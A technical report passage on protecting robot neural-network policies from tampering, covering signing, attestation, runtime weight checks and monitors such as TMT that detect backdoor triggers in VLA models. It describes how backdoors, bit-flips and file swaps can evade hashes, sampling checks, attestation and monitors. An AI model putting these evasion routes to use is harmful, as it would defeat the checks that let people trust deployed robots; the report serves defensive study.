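They then tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. After they supplied the missing rounding setting and the exact numeric format of each part of the network, seven matched on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor, the type used in NVIDIA's Jetson modules.

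The setting controls how the computer calculates a × b + c. Some processors can do this in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The difference is tiny, but it can change which quantised value the software chooses. With the single-step method off, files in all four formats that Liu and Tsai tested were identical on the two types of processor. Turning it off had no measurable effect on quality in a test of one model.

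Liu and Tsai also recalculated one model's calibration statistics from the same text that its publisher had used. None of the 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's, and quantising with the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A derivation record should therefore include the hash of the calculated statistics as well as the original data, and the publisher should keep the statistics file.

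These results complicate the test for a compromised quantisation tool, in which a maker runs two independent copies and compares their outputs. Both copies also need the same compiler settings and type of processor, or their outputs may differ even if neither is compromised.

A check that accepts small differences would leave room for an attack. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to one language model that passed their statistical test for tampering, yet the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They argue that a checker should require an exact match. They also note that *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes recording an error tolerance for each layer, which this kind of change could evade. The proposal is an individual's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

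Reproducing only a random sample of the file saves work but catches little. If an attacker alters m of a file's N blocks and a checker reproduces k of them, the chance of finding an altered block is at most:

k × m ÷ N

With one altered block in 10,000, reproducing 100 blocks gives a 1 per cent chance of detection.

Liu and Tsai found that neither Sharif's draft nor the machine-learning version of CycloneDX requires a record of the calibration statistics or enough detail to recreate the build. SLSA has fields that could hold this information but does not require it. Their experiments covered language models quantised on ordinary processors with llama.cpp. Compiled engines may be harder to reproduce, since even untampered builds can differ. A robot maker that can't reproduce its builds has to protect the build machine closely and rely on tests of the finished engine.

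### What Microsoft's toolchain signs

Microsoft signs the software releases of its Physical AI Toolchain, the cloud template for training robot policies. Microsoft's *Release Verification* explains how to check a release archive and its SPDX bill of materials. A successful check shows that the project's authorised build process produced the archive, that Sigstore's public log records the signing, and that the archive has not changed since it was signed. Microsoft's *Security Documentation* describes scripts that check downloaded software against recorded hashes.

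These checks cover the code that trains a policy but not the policy itself. A team could verify the toolchain, train a policy with it and store the checkpoint in the cloud, where someone else could overwrite it. In its threat model, Microsoft describes how checkpoints flow back to storage and to MLflow, an experiment-tracking system, but does not list signing trained policies as a control.

The threat model assigns a high risk to the way the template stores a model encryption key. But encryption doesn't show who made a policy, as the flaw in Unitree's update packages illustrates.

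A team using the toolchain could add an OMS signature after each training run and another after testing. It would need to keep the signing keys away from most of its users, because the template gives every new user administrator-level roles. If those roles also gave access to the keys, anyone who could overwrite a checkpoint could sign the replacement.

### Stolen keys and dishonest signers

Someone who steals a manufacturer's private key can sign an altered policy, and every robot that trusts the key will accept it. The manufacturer can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs files without revealing the key. The OpenSSF signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1*, supports such devices. But an intruder who controls the computer connected to the device may still be able to send it a malicious policy to sign.

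Splitting the authority to sign gives better protection than relying on one key. A robot could require signatures from any two of three keys, held by different people on separate computers, so that one stolen key would not be enough to approve a policy. The robot has to enforce this rule itself, because if a release server counts the signatures and then adds a single final one for the robot to check, an attacker needs only the server's key.

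The manufacturer also needs a way to replace a stolen key. It can keep a root key offline and use it only to sign the list of keys allowed to approve policies. When someone steals one of those keys, the manufacturer sends out a new list without it.

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the software while the company was building it, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, but better protection of the key would not have prevented it.

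A dishonest employee with permission to sign could sign a tampered policy. To reduce this risk, the manufacturer can have the training team sign the provenance record and a separate test team sign the approval, and set the robot to require both signatures. Someone outside both teams can repeat the conversion to catch tampering at that step. A public log of releases also makes it harder to hide an unauthorised one. Even so, both teams could unknowingly sign a policy that contains a backdoor.

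### Old versions with valid signatures

The usual defence against a rollback is a counter that can only go up, stored in protected hardware. If the counter stands at 7, the robot accepts policies numbered 7 or higher and refuses number 6, even though the manufacturer signed it. If the robot kept the counter in an ordinary file, an attacker with full control of the operating system could lower it.

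The manufacturer can give each policy a release number and a separate security number, and raise the security number only when older policies become unsafe. Operators can then return to an earlier policy that is still safe. For example, if releases 20, 21 and 22 all have security number 7, an operator can move freely between them. If the manufacturer finds a dangerous fault in release 20 and earlier, it can reissue 21 and 22 with security number 8.

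The robot should raise its counter only after the new policy has loaded and passed a basic test. Otherwise a faulty update could leave it with a broken policy and no permission to load the old one.

### Files changed between the check and loading

Thistle's sample code has the same kind of gap as Diffusers had. It verifies the file, then passes the file's location to a second program, which opens the file again. Any other program that can write to the file's folder could swap the file between the check and the second opening.

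To close the gap, the loading program can hash and load the same bytes in memory, or first make a private copy on disk, as in the procedure above. On Linux, dm-verity checks each block of a read-only disk partition whenever a program reads it, so it detects changes to the policy on disk even after the robot starts.

All of these measures still depend on a trustworthy operating system.

### Update frameworks

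A manufacturer can take its rules for replacing keys and handling old versions from The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates. TUF divides the work among four roles with separate keys.

| TUF role | What its signature covers | Attack it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys and how many must sign for each role | Continued use of a stolen key |
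| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files | Altered files |
| Snapshot | The current versions of the file lists | Mixing parts of different releases |
| Timestamp | The latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Hiding new releases from a device |

An attacker who controls the network can hide a security fix from a robot by continuing to present the release it already has as the latest. A version counter misses this attack, but TUF's timestamp soon expires, so the robot can detect that it is no longer receiving current information.

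CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is true only of the file's contents. A distributor can still offer an old signed model or hide a new one, attacks that TUF addresses but a simple OMS signature does not prevent.

Uptane adapts TUF for cars, which contain many small computers, and uses two repositories. The image repository holds signed descriptions of all the approved software, and its most important keys stay offline. The director repository lists which approved files each vehicle should install. A computer that performs Uptane's full check installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash.

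This arrangement would suit a mixed fleet of robots. An attacker who broke into the director could not make a robot accept a new malicious policy, because the image repository would not list it. The attacker might still send a robot an approved policy meant for a different robot model, so the signed description should name the compatible hardware and the robot should check that its own hardware matches. In Uptane, some smaller computers check updates only against the director, so a robot maker should use the full check on any computer that runs a policy.

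### Robots that stay offline

A robot in a mine or on a ship may have no network connection for months. If its manufacturer revokes a stolen key during that time, the robot won't receive the revocation. An attacker could then bring a USB drive containing a policy signed with that key, and the robot would accept it. Sigstore has a similar limit. The proof from the public log is stored with the policy, so an offline robot can verify the signature, but it can't check whether the manufacturer has since reported the entry as fraudulent.

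Expiry dates can limit how long an offline robot trusts a stolen signing key. The manufacturer could make its list of trusted keys valid for 30 days, after which an offline robot would refuse new policies until a technician brought a fresh list. The robot could keep working with the policy it already had. A shorter period gives a thief less time to use the key but requires more visits from technicians.

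The robot also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who set the clock back a month could make an expired list valid again. The robot can save its latest clock reading in protected storage and reject any earlier one, but this won't help if the clock stops while the power is off.

Requiring two signatures is especially valuable for these robots, because an attacker who steals one key still can't sign a policy the robot will accept, even if the robot never receives notice of the theft.

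## Proving which weights a robot is running

A manufacturer can't verify which policy a robot is running just by requesting the policy's hash, because an attacker who controls the operating system can return the approved file's hash while running other weights.

A correct hash shows only that the robot has a copy of the approved weights, even if the manufacturer sends a random number and requests a hash of the weights and the number together. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, but the attacker still has the approved file and can calculate the new hash from it.

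Evidence of which weights a robot is running has to come from a part of the robot that the attacker doesn't control. Many robot computers already have such a part, but as supplied it records how the computer started, not which policy it loaded.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A robot's computer starts in stages. Code built permanently into the chip loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads more firmware, and the firmware loads the operating system. In secure boot, each stage checks the next one's signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash, called a measurement, to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a protected component that stores measurements and keys. Another computer can later check these measurements as evidence of what the robot loaded.

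The TPM keeps measurements in registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register with a new measurement:

new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

If the bootloader's measurement is B and the firmware's is F, a register that starts at 0 ends at hash(hash(0, B), F). An attacker who replaces the firmware changes F and therefore the final value. Extending the register again can't restore the approved value, because finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible. The boot registers clear only when the computer restarts.

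A TPM can be a separate chip or a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor's hardware isolates from the main operating system. Arm's version, TrustZone, divides the processor into a normal world, where the operating system and the policy run, and a secure world with its own memory. An attacker with root access in the normal world can send requests to a TPM in the secure world but can't read its keys unless the secure world also has a flaw.

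### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, as Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues explain in *VECODI* (2026), a trusted component measures a device's software and signs the result with a key specific to that device. A remote verifier then compares the measurement with a known good one. On a robot with a TPM, a check works like this:

1. The manufacturer's server, acting as the verifier, sends a random number that it has never used before. This is the challenge.
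2. The TPM signs the challenge together with the current register values.
3. The robot returns the signed values and a log of every measurement.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate for that particular robot and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent.
5. The verifier recalculates the register values from the log and compares each measurement with its list of approved ones.

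Without the challenge, an attacker could record a good response before altering the robot and resend it whenever the verifier asked. The certificate prevents an attacker from forwarding the challenge to an unaltered robot of the same model and passing off its response, because that response would carry the wrong robot's signature.

The registers record what the computer loaded at startup. An attacker who later breaks into the running operating system, as UniPwn's discoverers did over Bluetooth, leaves the boot measurements unchanged, so the robot still passes attestation. Kiri and colleagues point out more generally that remote attestation certifies which software is installed but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards.

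### What a Jetson can attest

NVIDIA introduced a firmware TPM for its Jetson modules in its JetPack 6.1 software. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* lists the AGX Thor, AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano series as supported. The TPM runs in the secure world, so a robot maker doesn't have to add a chip.

NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* describes a tool that calculates the first register's expected value from the approved boot files. On Thor, these files are a bootloader, the secure-world firmware and UEFI, which starts the operating system. Other registers record settings and later boot steps. The maker can compare the values by hand or with an attestation server such as Keylime.

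None of these measurements covers the policy. A Jetson robot with only the standard measurements could pass attestation while running any weights, so the maker has to add the policy to the chain. A measured loading program can hash the weights, normalisation statistics and settings, then extend another register with the result before loading them. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can also measure files when programs open them. If the operating system is sound when the policy is measured and loaded, the signed register values will reflect the policy that the robot loaded, but not any later change in memory.

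The robot maker also has to turn on the underlying protection. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* describes generating keys, burning fuses in the module, enrolling keys in UEFI and signing the boot software. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*, which covers the Orin modules, explains that a separate TPM chip comes with a certificate from its vendor, but the robot maker or a contractor has to create one for a firmware TPM during manufacture. This process includes burning a secret 256-bit number into each module, and NVIDIA advises the manufacturer to discard its copy afterwards. Someone who obtained that number and another stored seed could probably recreate the robot's keys and sign false evidence in its name.

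Software updates can also change a robot's cryptographic identity. NVIDIA changed how the TPM generates one type of key between Jetson Linux 36.4.4 and 38.4. A robot manufacturer that upgrades its fleet between these versions has to keep the old TPM software, switch to another key type or issue new certificates.

The biggest gap is the graphics processor, where the neural network usually runs. Some of NVIDIA's separate graphics cards offer Confidential Computing, which isolates the card's work from the host's operating system. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* suggests that Jetson Thor doesn't support it. If so, an attacker with root access to a Thor can probably change the weights its graphics processor uses while the TPM keeps signing the original measurements. A policy server with a suitable card would have better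 protection, at least for weights in the card's memory.

### Robots on a customer's premises

A manufacturer can't guard a robot in a customer's factory. Microsoft's September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, recommends that a supplier release weights, keys and credentials only to a device that passes attestation, and only if provenance evidence supports the files that the device will load. Attestation covers the case where the computer is compromised, even if the model is genuine, and the provenance check covers a poisoned model loaded on an approved computer.

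A device can change after it passes attestation, so Microsoft treats the release as a lease that the device must renew with fresh evidence. For example, a robot might have to pass attestation every ten minutes to keep the key that decrypts its policy. The robot would need to stop safely before giving up the key, because the lease could expire while an arm was holding something heavy.

Withholding a key protects the approved weights from theft, but an attacker who wants to run different weights doesn't need the key. Controlling access to a robot's motors would be more useful. Microsoft advises suppliers to bind credentials to the approved software and to a limited set of actions. A robot maker could apply this by designing motor controllers that accept commands only from a computer holding a current credential. Even then, an attacker who broke in after start-up could use the credential, and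 could also renew it if the evidence covered only the boot stages.

Robots that work offline can't contact the supplier for each renewal. Microsoft says such devices must verify and enforce the rules locally, and should postpone risky operations when they can't produce acceptable evidence. On a robot, a separate safety controller could store the approved measurements and act as the verifier.

Technicians make legitimate changes on site, such as recalibrating an arm. Under Microsoft's approach, these changes show up as departures from the approved state, and the device doesn't automatically accept them as the new standard. The maker would therefore need a quick way to approve new calibration files. Microsoft also notes that some threats require physical protection because measurements can't reveal them. For example, a customer could disconnect the approved computer and attach another one to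 the motors.

### Five ways to look beyond start-up

Researchers have proposed several ways to obtain evidence after a device has started. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) hashes the weights on the graphics processor that will use them. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly checks a few randomly chosen layers of a language model. VECODI (Kiri and colleagues) signs a proof for each result that a small device produces. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) looks for changes in a chip's power consumption. *TAT* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks an industrial arm's motion instead of its software.

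| Method | Test hardware | Detection | Cost | Robot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hashing | Intel Xe graphics processors | No tampering test reported | 100 GB hashed in seconds, compared with minutes on a CPU | No |
| AttestLLM | 8-core Arm processor, 16 GB of memory | Every fine-tuned layer failed the check | 8.3% (8-bit) or 9.3% (4-bit) more time per token | No |
| VECODI | Arm Cortex-M33 microcontroller board | Blocked every attack in a few directed tests | 0.83 ms (0.07%) per result, plus 230 ms for the signature | No |
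| Michscan | Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller | All 1,200 altered models, using five measurements | Five runs of a test input per check | No |
| TAT | Open-source robot arm | Detected changes to motion settings | At most 0.14% more time and 2.30% more memory | Yes |

The detection results aren't directly comparable because the methods detect different things. The only method tested on a robot doesn't examine the policy.

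### Hashing weights on the graphics processor

Normally a CPU hashes the model before the computer copies it to the graphics processor's memory. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker can alter the weights after this check but before the graphics processor uses them. Their system instead hashes the copy that the graphics processor will use, in that processor's own memory.

The system splits the model into pieces, hashes many of them at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Each hash in the tree covers the hashes below it, so the single hash at the top covers the whole model. After an update to one layer, the system needs to recalculate only the hashes on the path from that layer to the top.

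Hashing speed matters because the robot's processor also has to keep producing actions. Spoczynski and Melara give one terabyte per second as a typical memory speed for a graphics processor. At that rate, just reading π0's 14 GB of weights takes 14 milliseconds, and hashing them adds more. A robot that computes a new action every 20 milliseconds would have little time left, so it would have to spread each check over many actions or run it during pauses.

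A fast hash still doesn't prove which weights are running if the attacker controls the operating system that starts the hashing program and reports its result. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future features that depend on Intel's TDX Connect, which extends a protected virtual machine to a graphics processor. TDX Connect would suit a policy server better than a robot's onboard Jetson.

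The paper's sample loading code also reopens the model file after hashing it, which leaves the same gap as in Thistle's sample code.

### Random checks of a few layers

AttestLLM, by Zhang and colleagues, aims to stop a reseller from replacing the language model on a phone or similar device. TrustZone typically provides only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory, far too little for a large model. Running the whole model in secure memory in small pieces made each token take five to seven times longer. AttestLLM instead runs the model in the normal world, the part of the system outside TrustZone's protection, and gives a protected environment 512 MB of memory, enough to examine a few layers at a time.

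Before release, the manufacturer adjusts each layer slightly so that its outputs on secret test inputs encode a signature that averages 20 bits per layer. While the device is in use, the protected environment chooses layers at random, copies them into its own memory, runs the test inputs through them and compares the resulting bits with the signature. It blocks the model if any bit is wrong. In the main tests, it ran a check after every 100 tokens.

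The chance of missing a change depends on how many layers the attacker altered. Suppose the attacker has altered one of 32 layers and each round checks four:

chance that one round misses it = 28 ÷ 32 = 0.875

chance that 20 independent rounds all miss it = 0.875²⁰ ≈ 0.07

In Zhang and colleagues' example, an attacker who alters four of 32 layers has about a 0.4 per cent chance of escaping detection over ten rounds. With one altered layer, the chance is 26 per cent. One layer may be enough, since Gao and colleagues made OpenVLA fail every task by flipping three bits in a single layer.

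To see how long detection would take on a robot, consider OpenVLA, whose language model also has 32 layers. With 8-bit weights, four of these layers take up roughly 0.8 GB, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second could check them about once a second. If a policy of this size sent 50 commands a second, the results would be:

| Rounds | Chance that every round misses the altered layer | Time | Commands sent |
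|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 1 s | 50 |
| 8 | 34% | 8 s | 400 |
| 20 | 7% | 20 s | 1,000 |
| 35 | 0.9% | 35 s | 1,750 |

Detection takes eight rounds on average, or 400 commands, and an arm can injure someone with far fewer. Sampling can therefore find a lasting change and limit how long it persists, but the robot needs other protection against the first dangerous movements.

The robot could also check every layer once, in random order, before repeating any, which would find a lasting change within eight rounds. But an attacker who saw which layers the robot had already checked could alter one of them and restore it before the next cycle. The attacker would have no such safe period if the robot chose layers independently at random each round.

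This arithmetic assumes that the checker reads the weights in use. An attacker could run a different model and keep the approved one in memory only for the checker to read. AttestLLM defends against this with a protected timer, a random choice of layers and a hypervisor (a program beneath the operating system) that monitors the model's memory for changes. Zhang and colleagues explain why these defences should work but report no measurements of this attack. They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy, which is false if the attacker has root access to the robot.

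The signature bits are also a coarse test. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a whole model on other data, every layer failed, but about 85 per cent of the bits were still correct. They did not test a much smaller change, such as a few flipped bits in the weights, which might leave all of a layer's signature bits correct. A robot maker knows exactly which weights it approved, so it could store a hash of each layer in the protected environment instead. Hashes for 32 layers would take up about a kilobyte and would catch any change to a layer that the robot checked.

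### A signed proof for every result

VECODI provides stronger evidence than a periodic check because it links each result to the model that produced it. It runs on microcontrollers, small computers that often read sensors or control individual parts of a machine. The secure world checks the model and its code against approved hashes and locks them in memory. It then switches off interrupts so that no other software can intervene while the code reads the sensor and runs the network.

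Afterwards the secure world signs a statement covering the code, the model's identity, the settings supplied with the request, the output and a counter. The counter serves as a challenge, because a verifier that has the current count will reject an old proof.

Kiri and colleagues tested an image classifier of about 76 kB. Each result took 1,161.76 milliseconds, compared with 1,160.93 without the protection. The difference of 0.07 per cent excludes the time needed for signing, because they assume the unprotected device would have to sign its results too. The protected device takes about 20 per cent longer than one that signs nothing. In the security tests, the board blocked attempts to read the protected model, overwrite its code, replay an old request, exceed the permitted number of runs and forge the link to the model.

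A robot policy would be much harder to protect this way. π0's weights take up about 180,000 times as much space as this classifier. Switching off interrupts for more than a second would also leave a robot's computer unable to react to a fall or an emergency signal. A faster processor would shorten the pause, but the design assumes a single-core processor. *ARTO* (2026) shows that attestation can check the execution of autopilot software on robotic vehicles within their real-time limits, although such software is very different from a large neural network.

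The proof also covers only the path from sensor to output. If ordinary software then passes the output to the motors, it could change the command. To prevent this, the motor controller would have to check the signature on each command before acting on it, and signing would delay every movement.

### Checking power consumption

A processor's power use depends on the numbers it handles, so a change to a model's weights slightly alters the power the processor draws. Michscan uses this to check the weights without access to them or help from the model's owner. Paul and Zuzak measured the power through a small resistor in the supply to an STM32F303RC microcontroller.

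While the model is known to be clean, the user runs one fixed input 500 times and records the power consumption each time. One recording becomes a template, and the other 499 show how much clean recordings normally differ from it. Later, the user runs the same input at least five more times and uses a statistical test, the Mann–Whitney U-test, to check whether the new recordings differ more from the template than the clean ones did.

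Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on four small models, each with 100 backdoored, 100 poisoned and 100 bit-flipped versions. With five measurements, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 clean tests. In a further experiment, it detected changes to a single bit.

With three measurements, depending on the model and the attack, Michscan found between 9 and 84 per cent of the altered models and wrongly flagged between 26 and 77 per cent of the clean ones. Paul and Zuzak note that the statistical test needs at least five measurements. But at the very strict threshold they chose, a sound test should rarely flag a clean model even with three. The false alarms suggest that the recordings may not have met the test's assumptions, so the perfect score with five measurements needs independent confirmation.

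Michscan requires a new template for every device and after every approved change to the model. It also can't identify the cause of an anomaly, which might be a failing component or a change in temperature. A Jetson would be harder to measure because it runs many programs at once, and their power use would mix with the policy's. An attacker with enough storage could also run the approved model whenever the fixed test input appeared and a different model the rest of the time. Paul and Zuzak assume a tiny device has no room for a second application, but a Jetson may well have room.

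### Checking the motion of an industrial arm

A robot's movements provide evidence that doesn't depend on the contents of its memory. *PAtt*, an earlier system, combined evidence from memory and movement by encoding measurements of an industrial controller's memory into the way it moved a robot arm. A remote verifier could then use the arm's sensor readings to check the controller's program and data. On a real controller and arm, PAtt detected the tested attacks with 97 per cent accuracy.

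TAT, a system by Yao and colleagues, checks a robot arm's movement for what they call trajectory integrity, meaning that the motion follows its intended path. It represents a task as a graph of motion events and their timing, then combines recorded events with joint measurements to verify what the arm did. Yao and colleagues tested it on an open-source arm with real task programs, changing various settings that affect motion.

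This approach could catch tampering that a hash of the weights would miss, such as a swapped file of normalisation statistics. It could also expose commands that an attacker altered after the policy produced them. The verifier would still need joint readings that the attacker couldn't falsify.

TAT suits an arm that repeats a programmed movement, because the maker knows the correct path in advance. A VLA model chooses a different path each time an object or a person moves, so the verifier would need a range of acceptable paths. The verifier would flag normal behaviour if that range were too narrow, but a wide range could let an attacker make small but harmful changes. Checking motion also would not reveal a backdoored policy before its trigger appeared.

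## Testing and monitoring what a policy does

A robot can pass attestation and still misbehave, because the approved policy may contain a backdoor. Robot makers therefore need to examine behaviour too. They can compare a policy's actions with those of the tested version, run trials, and monitor the policy's internal activity for signs of a trigger. They can also limit what the motors can do.

### Comparing actions on recorded observations

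In a comparison test, an engineer gives the tested version and the deployed version the same observations saved from earlier runs, including camera images, joint readings and instructions, then compares their actions. Both versions must also start from the same random noise. A flow-matching policy such as π0.5 produces actions by refining this noise, so two identical copies will produce different actions if the noise differs.

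The engineer should compare the final commands in physical units, because swapped normalisation statistics don't change the networks' own outputs.

A common measure divides the size of the difference by the size of the original action:

difference = ‖deployed − tested‖ ÷ ‖tested‖

Suppose the tested version moves an arm 3 mm sideways and 4 mm forwards, a straight-line distance of 5 mm. If the deployed version moves it 3.1 mm sideways and 4 mm forwards, the difference is 0.1 ÷ 5, or 2 per cent.

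The difference in actions should be zero if the files, software and type of chip are the same and the settings make the arithmetic repeatable. Otherwise, some difference is normal. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) point out in *LoopQ* that identical weights can produce different actions if two programs prepare images differently or add numbers in a different order. Quantisation adds further differences.

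To set a tolerance, a team can convert the approved checkpoint several times, run the results on several robots, and record the largest difference for each observation. Any clearly larger difference deserves investigation. An average over all observations is less useful because it can hide one bad case. Bukhari and colleagues tested one 4-bit version of π0.5 that differed from the original by an average of 12 per cent over 16 frames, with a median of 2 per cent. If 15 of those frames were close to the median, the other differed by about 160 per cent.

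Staying within the tolerance doesn't guarantee that a policy works. Several quantised versions of π0.5 differed from the original by 0.2 to 3.6 per cent, yet nearly all completed about 97 per cent of LIBERO tasks. Another version, quantised with a method from *ActQuant* (2026), differed by 3.3 per cent and lost 2.3 percentage points on LIBERO-plus, a harder benchmark that changes features such as camera angle, lighting and wording. The version that differed by 3.6 per cent lost almost nothing on that benchmark.

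### Why small differences grow

A robot's actions determine what it observes next, so a small error can lead to a situation where the policy makes a larger one. Suppose each step adds 0.1 mm of error and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps, the total is:

error = 0.1 × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) mm

After 200 steps, the error is about 5 mm if the policy slightly corrects its errors (g = 0.98) and about 257 mm if it slightly amplifies them (g = 1.02).

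In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) compared the original GR00T N1.7 with a 2-bit version, starting both from the same position with the same noise. The original opened the correct drawer after 19 requests for new actions. The 2-bit version reached for the wrong drawer and stalled, and the correct drawer was still closed after 38 requests.

Their explanation also shows why recorded observations can miss a change. Consider a network that calculates:

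output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If x₂ is zero in every recorded observation, someone could change w₂ from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the test results. When the robot later reaches a state where x₂ is 1, the output is wrong by 0.4.

A stronger test runs the deployed version on a simulated robot and compares its actions with those the tested version would take in the same states. *ActQuant* used this method in 50 runs on LIBERO-Goal to measure how far a quantised policy departed from its original as each run progressed. The test includes states missing from the recordings, but still only those the robot reaches.

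The same error can matter more at one moment than at another. In *DyQ-VLA* (2026), researchers added the same offset to a robot's actions at different steps in two runs, and one run recovered while the other failed. A team may therefore need a tighter error tolerance at delicate moments, such as just before a grasp.

Even untampered copies of a policy sometimes produce different results. Bukhari and colleagues ran identical policy files on three types of NVIDIA processor, and the outcomes matched in 90 to 99 per cent of episodes. So if a policy succeeds at a few tasks on one computer and fails at them on another, that is weak evidence of tampering.

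### What failure-free trials can prove

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 500 trials without a failure, a tester can infer that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. To infer a rate below one in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 trials without a failure, which would take 208 days of continuous testing at one minute per trial.

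The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Fifty attempts at each of ten tasks provide little evidence of how a policy will perform on an eleventh. Bukhari and colleagues found that some quantised policies with no significant loss on LIBERO lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points on LIBERO-plus.

Comparing two imperfect versions also takes many trials. Bukhari and colleagues calculate that 200 episodes can reliably reveal only differences larger than 9.4 percentage points, while 2,000 can reveal a difference of 1.6 points. Giving both versions the same tasks and starting positions helps, because the tester can then concentrate on the tasks where their outcomes differ.

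None of these trials can reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears. Suppose the trigger is one of 1,000 household objects, and each trial includes one of them at random. A tester would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger at least once. If the policy normally fails 3 per cent of the time, it would also fail about 90 times for other reasons, so a failure caused by the trigger would not stand out. Trigger words are even harder to find by chance. MuTRAP's trigger, "herical", is one of about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings.

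*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a model can contain a backdoor even though no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads outputs can distinguish it from an honestly trained model. The paper calls such backdoors black-box undetectable. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

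Reading the weights may not reveal a backdoor either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deep networks whose weights the tester can see, and its guarantee holds however much computing power the tester has. Several detectors catch the VLA attacks demonstrated so far, which don't use these constructions. A hash check would still expose a backdoored file swapped in for a clean one.

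### How TMT detects an active trigger

A runtime monitor checks for a trigger's effects while the robot works, so it doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. *TMT* (October 2026) describes a monitor of the same name that learns a VLA policy's normal internal activity from runs with no trigger present.

A VLA model converts images and instructions into tokens, each represented by a list of numbers, and passes them through many layers. The first part of TMT learns what the tokens entering these layers normally look like, given the previous request. The second part learns how tokens normally change from one layer to the next and measures how far the actual change is from its prediction. TMT raises an alarm if either part's score exceeds a threshold that the defender sets using other benign runs.

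The main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT with backdoors from three attacks. BadVLA makes tasks fail, GoBA redirects the robot to another goal, and DropVLA opens the gripper. The researchers trained TMT on three long LIBERO tasks and tested it on others. In the table, a request is one call to the policy for new actions, and the delay is an average over detected runs.

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Benign runs with a false alarm | False alarms in 10,000 benign runs | Delay after the trigger appears |
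|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 57 | 0 requests |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 857 | 0.28 requests |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0 | 5.68 requests |

The false-alarm rates differ because each attack produces a different policy, and TMT has to learn each policy's normal activity separately. The rate for DropVLA was zero, but the published percentages fit a test of 250 benign runs, so the 3 ÷ n rule allows a true rate of up to 1.2 per cent, or 120 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

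At the GoBA rate, a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day would have about 36 false alarms an hour. If a trigger appeared in ten of those runs, TMT would detect about eight of them and raise 856 false alarms on the other 9,990, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Operators who had to stop a robot for each alarm would probably soon ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off.

TMT works much better when it is trained on every task the robot performs. With that training, it detected 95.4 per cent of GoBA runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.6 per cent, or 60 alarms a day. TMT therefore suits a factory robot with a short list of tasks better than a household robot that constantly receives new requests.

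The delay matters most for DropVLA, because after an average of nearly six requests the gripper may already have opened and dropped what it was holding.

TMT also has to flag a suspicious run on a familiar task before it can work as reported on unfamiliar ones. Once both of its parts have flagged such a run, TMT chooses one pair of neighbouring layers, and the second part monitors the change between them. The tests on unfamiliar tasks took place after this choice. Without the second part, TMT detected only 0.57 per cent of GoBA runs and 15.2 per cent of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks, so a trigger that first appeared during an unfamiliar task would probably go unnoticed.

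### The test on a real arm

The researchers also tested TMT on a π0.5 policy with a GoBA backdoor, running on a WidowX AI arm. They trained the monitor on two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. The monitor detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

The published percentages are consistent with 60 benign runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5 per cent. The test also does not show that TMT's more complicated method was necessary, because random network distillation, a general anomaly detector from 2018 that used only the robot's state readings, had the same perfect score. In simulation, that detector had caught only 0.57 per cent of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the physical test was easier.

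### Removing a backdoor by self-distillation

*TMT* also describes a way to repair a backdoored policy without a clean copy. The defender makes two copies of the policy, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that keeps learning. The defender then runs two matching simulations side by side, one with the trigger and one without.

The teacher sees only the simulation without the trigger, and both simulated robots carry out its actions. This keeps the two scenes matched except for the trigger. The student learns to copy the teacher's action from either view, by minimising:

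‖student(clean view) − teacher(clean view)‖² + ‖student(triggered view) − teacher(clean view)‖²

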